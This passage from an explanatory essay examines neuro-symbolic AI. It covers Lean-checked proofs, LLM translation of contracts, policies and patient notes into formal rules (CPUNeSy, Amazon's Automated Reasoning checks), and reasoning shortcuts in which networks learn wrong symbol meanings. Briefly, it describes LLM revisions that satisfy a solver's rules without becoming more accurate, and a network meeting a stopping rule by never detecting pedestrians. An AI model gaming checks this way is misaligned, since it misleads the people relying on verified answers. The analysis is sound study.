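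Other models provide similar evidence. A post in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* says that the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 olympiad used no tools, including Lean. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi quotes a comment that two public models had since proved one of the ten August results in their ordinary chat interfaces. The second example is weaker because chat products can often run code and the models may have benefited from knowing that a proof existed.

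Once a proof is found, it still has to be checked. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions*, about an earlier set of research-level proofs in ordinary language, acknowledges that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs it released four days earlier, and 14 others had needed repairs. Even if a neural network found the local smoothing proof alone, someone outside the field can rely on it because of the Lean version.

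Symbolic programs may have contributed to a proof even if it was first written in ordinary language. A company could train a model by rewarding it for proofs that Lean accepts, and the model could then use what it learned when writing proofs in English. Belle and Marcus complain that the use of symbolic tools in training is not always acknowledged.

Two experiments would help show how much the neural network and the checker each contribute to finding proofs. One would train two copies of a model identically, except that only one would receive a checker's verdicts. The other would give a single model the same open problems with and without Lean, and with equal computing, as Ishay and Lee did for a solver with their largest Zebra puzzles. In both, the researchers would formalise all the proofs afterwards and count only the correct ones. If the versions without Lean proved nearly as many theorems,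 the ability to find proofs would come from the neural network. If they produced many plausible arguments that failed when formalised, the checker's contribution would be large.

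## Checking answers about contracts, policies and patients against formal rules

Banks, insurers and hospitals could use guarantees like Lean's, but their rules and records are in ordinary language. If an LLM translates them correctly into a formal language and the solver is sound, the answer is right. But a sound solver doesn't guarantee a correct translation, which depends on the LLM and on the text itself. Unlike a clue in a Zebra puzzle, which has one intended meaning, a contract clause may have several defensible ones.

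### Two valid proofs from one clause

Suppose a contract says that a supplier's new price applies "unless notice is given within 30 days". The supplier writes to a customer on 1 March. The customer receives the letter on 5 March and gives notice on 2 April. The contract doesn't say when the 30 days begin, so an LLM could write either of these rules:

Counting from the letter: new price applies ↔ (notice date − letter date) > 30

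Counting from receipt: new price applies ↔ (notice date − receipt date) > 30

The customer took 32 days under the first rule and 28 under the second, so the solver proves that the new price applies in the first case but not in the second. Both proofs are valid, so rechecking their steps would not help. Someone has to decide what the clause means, perhaps from the rest of the contract or the law on notices.

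The LLM also has to interpret "unless". Read strictly, the clause covers only what happens without timely notice. The ↔ sign adds that timely notice stops the increase, which is surely what the parties meant. With a one-way rule, the solver could not determine whether the increase applies to a customer who gave notice in time.

Testing the answers may not expose a wrong rule. If the customer had given notice on 10 March, both rules would have produced the same answer. *LEANGUARD* (2026) mentions recent work in which researchers trained a model to detect wrong translations that leave the solver's verdict unchanged.

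### What CPUNeSy lets a model write

One way to reduce the risk is to restrict what the LLM can tell the solver. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CPUNeSy*, describe a system in which the LLM may propose only facts and simple rules of the form "if A and B, then C". A question about a particular case goes through four stages:

1. The LLM reads the case twice and lists the relevant facts each time. Its permitted vocabulary leaves out every term that a rule can derive, so it can report that someone refused to sign a contract but not that this person is liable.
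2. A checker compares the proposed facts with the source and rejects any that lack support.
3. A solver derives the answer and records which facts and rules it used.
4. The system gives the answer if the two attempts agree and every check succeeds. Otherwise it abstains.

In one of the test cases, Chen and Zhou sign a form agreeing to conclude a service contract within thirty days, and Chen then refuses without cause. The LLM extracts four facts, including the agreement and the refusal. Rules from Chinese law then establish that the form is a preliminary contract, that Chen broke the duty to conclude the main contract, and that Zhou may claim damages. The LLM could not have bypassed these rules by listing Zhou's right to damages as a fact.

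The experiments implemented only part of this design. In the test that included Chen's case, the prompt asked the LLM to keep to the vocabulary, but no program enforced this. Li and colleagues later tested a program that enforces the vocabulary, and it rejected all 120 forbidden conclusions they inserted. For contracts, an LLM confirmed each fact by rereading the source document, but for medical notes a program checked only that the values had the right type and units and that the two attempts matched.

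### Checked answers and fallback answers

Chen's case is one of 240 legal questions that require two to four rules. In half of them, a step in the reasoning is missing, so the tempting conclusion doesn't follow. The model K3 scored 84.6% with chain of thought and 87.9% when it also had the relevant rules. It scored 98.8% with one translation and a solver, and 97.1% with CPUNeSy, which abstained on seven questions and got the other 233 right. The solver accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The test suits a solver, because a program generated the facts behind each story and the solver had a matching set of rules.

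Two weaker models scored lower with CPUNeSy than without it, with DeepSeek falling from 84.6% to 76.7% and Qwen2.5-72B from 90.0% to 82.1%. Li and colleagues link this to mistakes that both attempts shared. If two attempts each misread 10% of yes-or-no questions, they will agree on a wrong answer 1% of the time when their errors are independent, but 10% of the time when the same wording misleads both. Further attempts won't help if the wording misleads them too.

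Two public tests provide stronger evidence. In ContractNLI, a system must decide whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. MedCalc-Bench Verified has 1,100 questions that require finding values in a patient's note and entering them into one of 55 medical calculators. When CPUNeSy abstained, a fallback used the same LLM's ordinary answer. The table uses the published counts to separate CPUNeSy's own answers from the fallback answers. The best baseline is chain of thought for ContractNLI, and the LLM with the calculator's formula in its prompt for MedCalc.

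| Test and model | Best baseline | Checked answers | Agreed "neither", no certificate | Fallback answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContractNLI, Seed 2.0 Lite | 79.6% | 513 of 588 (87.2%) | 331 of 376 (88.0%) | 36 of 73 (49.3%) | 84.9% |
| ContractNLI, DeepSeek | 79.9% | 872 of 991 (88.0%) | 610 of 680 (89.7%) | 260 of 420 (61.9%) | 83.3% |
| MedCalc, Seed 2.0 Lite | 76.2% | 797 of 858 (92.9%) | – | 194 of 242 (80.2%) | 90.1% |
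| MedCalc, DeepSeek | 85.5% | 698 of 733 (95.2%) | – | 296 of 367 (80.7%) | 90.4% |

Without the fallback, and with every abstention counted as an error, CPUNeSy beat the best baseline only with Seed on ContractNLI. On MedCalc with DeepSeek, it scored 63.5%, 22 points below the baseline. Whether abstaining is worth the lower score depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

About one in eight of the certified answers on ContractNLI was wrong. When both attempts produced the answer that a contract neither supported nor contradicted a statement, the system gave that answer without a certificate. These uncertified answers were right slightly more often than the certified ones. The questions may have been easier, but on this test a certificate was a poor guide to which answers to trust.

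On MedCalc, the calculators gave the right result for every question when they received the right values, so all 96 wrong answers that passed the checks came from misread notes. Li and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that an LLM "can misread a contract or clinical note even when the subsequent inference passes verification".

The paper's figures suggest that the combined system's gains over the MedCalc baseline, 13.9 points for Seed and 4.9 for DeepSeek, come from the checked answers, although the paper states that they do not. When CPUNeSy withholds an answer, the combined system uses the baseline's answer, so it can beat the baseline only on the questions that CPUNeSy answers. By subtraction, the baseline got about 75% of those right with Seed and 88% with DeepSeek, compared with 92.9% and 95.2% for the checked answers.

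A separate comparison on ContractNLI measured the effect of having an LLM reread the contract when the two translations already agree. Rereading doesn't catch every error, since an LLM can misunderstand a contract in the same way twice. With DeepSeek, it removed 63 of 252 wrong answers but also 51 right ones. That is 114 extra abstentions to avoid 63 errors, so the step is worthwhile if an error is at least 1.8 times as bad as an abstention. With Seed, it removed 8 of 128 wrong answers and 14 right ones, which raises the threshold to 2.75.

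### How Amazon turns a policy into rules

Amazon sells a similar system, Automated Reasoning checks, to companies that want to verify what their chatbots tell customers. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains how it works. An LLM goes through a policy document passage by passage and writes variables and logical rules for each. The system then merges variables that mean the same thing and combines the rules into one model of the policy. The company's experts can read the rules in structured English, test them on examples and correct them.

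To check a chatbot's answer, three LLMs each translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. An SMT solver compares the translations by meaning, so differently written formulas can still count as agreeing. The confidence score of a claim is the share of translations that imply it, and by default all three must. The solver then compares the claim with the policy. The main verdicts are:

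| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | The policy and the premises imply the conclusion |
| Invalid | They contradict the conclusion |
| Satisfiable | They allow the conclusion but don't imply it |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the policy |
| Translation ambiguous | Too few translations agree |
| No translation | The policy's variables cannot express the text |

An and colleagues illustrate this with a park's admission policy. A senior with $35.40 wants to visit in the low season, and a chatbot replies that this is not enough. The low-season fee is $37.50, which comes to $35.75 after the 40% senior discount, a $10 processing fee and 10% tax. But the visitor can also buy $15 of credit for $9. Using credit cuts the discount to 25%, so admission and processing come to $38.125 before tax. The visitor then pays $23.125 in cash and $9 for the credit, or $35.34 in total with tax. The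 solver found this option, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's answer.

Even this example depends on how one interprets "the final expense", the amount that the policy taxes. The calculation applies the tax to the $32.125 that the visitor pays. If the tax applied to the $38.125 admission fee instead, the total would be $35.94 and the chatbot would be right.

Comparing three translations of the question and answer would not expose this problem, because all three rely on the same model of the policy. If that model counts a notice period from the date of the letter, every check that uses it will too. The company's experts have to notice the ambiguity when they review the rules.

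### What 99% soundness measures

Amazon's headline figure is a "soundness" above 99%, which An and colleagues define in an unusual way:

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved / all decisions)

They tested the system on 563 questions with answers, based on public documents, and ran each three times. This made 1,689 decisions, 1,131 on correct answers and 558 on answers that the system should not approve. These are some of the results:

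| Method | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Soundness | Share of approvals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, three translations agree | 169 (14.9%) | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| Amazon, one translation | 317 (28.0%) | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% |
| Three LLM judges agree | 366 (32.4%) | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% |
| LINC | 75 (6.6%) | 1 | 99.9% | 98.7% |

In this test, 94.4% of approved answers were right, so about one approval in 18 was wrong. A customer might mistake the 99.4% soundness for this figure. Soundness also rewards systems for withholding approval. A system that approved nothing would score 100%, and LINC had the highest soundness even though it failed to translate 696 of the 1,689 cases.

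Amazon's system did not approve 1,510 decisions, or 89.4%. These include answers it found invalid and answers it could not decide, but An and colleagues do not report the undecided share separately. They argue that a refusal is not a failure, because the chatbot can revise its answer or pass the customer to a person. They chose their definition because companies wanted to know how often any given request would lead to a wrong approval.

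The comparison with LLM judges is less favourable to the symbolic method than the headline result suggests. With one translation, Amazon's system approved 317 correct answers and 27 wrong ones. Three LLMs that read the policy directly and had to agree approved 366 correct answers and 30 wrong ones, almost the same ratio. Requiring three matching translations cut the system's wrong approvals to 10 but nearly halved the number of correct answers it approved. Unlike the LLM judges, the solver lists the rules behind each verdict.

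Nobody had reviewed the formal policies in that test. In a smaller test of 62 decisions on Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of human review raised the share of correct answers approved from 25.0% to 45.5% and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. The reviewers had seen about two-thirds of the test cases while making their corrections.

In their work, a real airline policy first denies refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and later lists exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline refused to board. The LLM turned both passages into rules without exceptions, so the solver found a contradiction. The policy also offers a refund after a five-hour delay but doesn't say whether passengers who travelled anyway can claim it, and only the airline can clarify that.

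An LLM can also use the solver's feedback to revise answers that the system did not approve. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. But the same system gave the feedback and judged the result, so the revisions could satisfy the formal rules without making the answers more accurate. In a similar experiment on the public documents, the published rates imply that three LLM judges rejected about 43% of the revised answers that Amazon's system approved. Those judges also reject many correct answers, so the true error rate is probably lower.

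### When a network gives symbols the wrong meanings

An LLM has already learned roughly what "refund" means before it translates a policy, but other neuro-symbolic systems contain a network that must learn what its symbols mean during training. The network turns an image into symbols, fixed rules turn the symbols into an answer, and training usually checks only the answer. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a way of assigning the symbols that fits the training answers as well as possible but gives the symbols the wrong meanings. This differs from a shortcut on CLadder, which skips the causal rules, because the system still applies its rules correctly to the wrongly assigned symbols.

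Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain this with handwritten digits. A network sees two images and has to give their sum. Suppose it reads each image separately and trains on only two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Both of these readings fit:

| Image | Correct reading | Wrong reading |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
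| 2 | 2 | 4 |

The wrong reading gives 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5, so it gets every training answer right and never breaks the rule of addition. It fails on 4 + 2, where it gives 3 + 4 = 7. There are ten ways to read the first pair of images and six to read the second, so 60 readings fit the training data and only one is correct.

More examples can solve the problem. Including the example 4 + 4 = 8 forces the network to read 4 correctly, and the sum of 9 then determines how it must read 5. Including 4 + 2 = 6 does the same for 2 and 3. But if the network reads both images together, it could report any two digits with the right sum, and more examples would not prevent this.

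In general, reasoning shortcuts arise when different combinations of symbols lead to the same answer and the network is flexible enough to learn the wrong one. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces them to symmetries in the rules. Unconnected groups of symbols can change meaning independently, as the two pairs of digits do above.

Some rules don't determine what a network's labels mean, however much data there is. Marconato and colleagues describe a car that must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light. A network that labels pedestrians as red lights makes the right decision every time. But if the same network controls an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency, it will drive at pedestrians. Its explanations are also wrong, because it reports a red light when it stops for a pedestrian.

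Penalties for breaking a rule can make matters worse. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) points out that a network can satisfy "if P then Q" by never reporting P. For example, a self-driving car can satisfy a rule about stopping for pedestrians by never detecting any. This is most likely when training relies mainly on the rules and has few labelled answers. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) finds that shortcuts can affect any design whose training does not measure the quality of the symbols, so changing the type of system doesn't remove the problem.

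### Finding and preventing reasoning shortcuts

Accuracy on the final answers cannot reveal a reasoning shortcut, so researchers use test sets that also record the correct symbols. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) uses confusion matrices, tables that compare each true digit with the network's reading of it. The wrong reading above would score 100% on the training sums and 0% on the digits. Another test keeps the same network but changes the rule, for example from addition to multiplication. The network then reads 4 × 5 as 3 × 6 and answers 18 instead of 20.

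The most direct remedy is to label some of the symbols. In the digit example, labelling one 4 and one 2 is enough, because the sums determine the other two digits. For a driving system, people would have to mark pedestrians and traffic lights in many images, and avoiding that work is one reason to train on answers alone.

Training on several tasks at once also helps, if the tasks distinguish the symbols. If the network has to learn the products of the same two pairs as well as their sums, only 4 of the 60 readings remain. In three of these, the network still swaps the digits within at least one pair, because neither addition nor multiplication depends on their order. Subtraction does depend on order, so learning the differences would leave only the correct reading.

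Other remedies work on the images. Reconstruction makes the network redraw its input from its symbols, which discourages it from using one symbol for two different things. But the network could still swap the names of 4 and 5 and redraw both perfectly. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes giving the network prototypes, which are typical examples of each symbol, to compare with new images. According to Marconato and colleagues, finding an effective remedy that doesn't require much labelling is an open problem.

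Where labels are too expensive, researchers can train several networks separately and compare their symbols. If the networks all get the sums right but classify the digits differently, the training data do not determine what the symbols mean. Agreement is weaker evidence that the data do, because the networks may all have learned the same shortcut.
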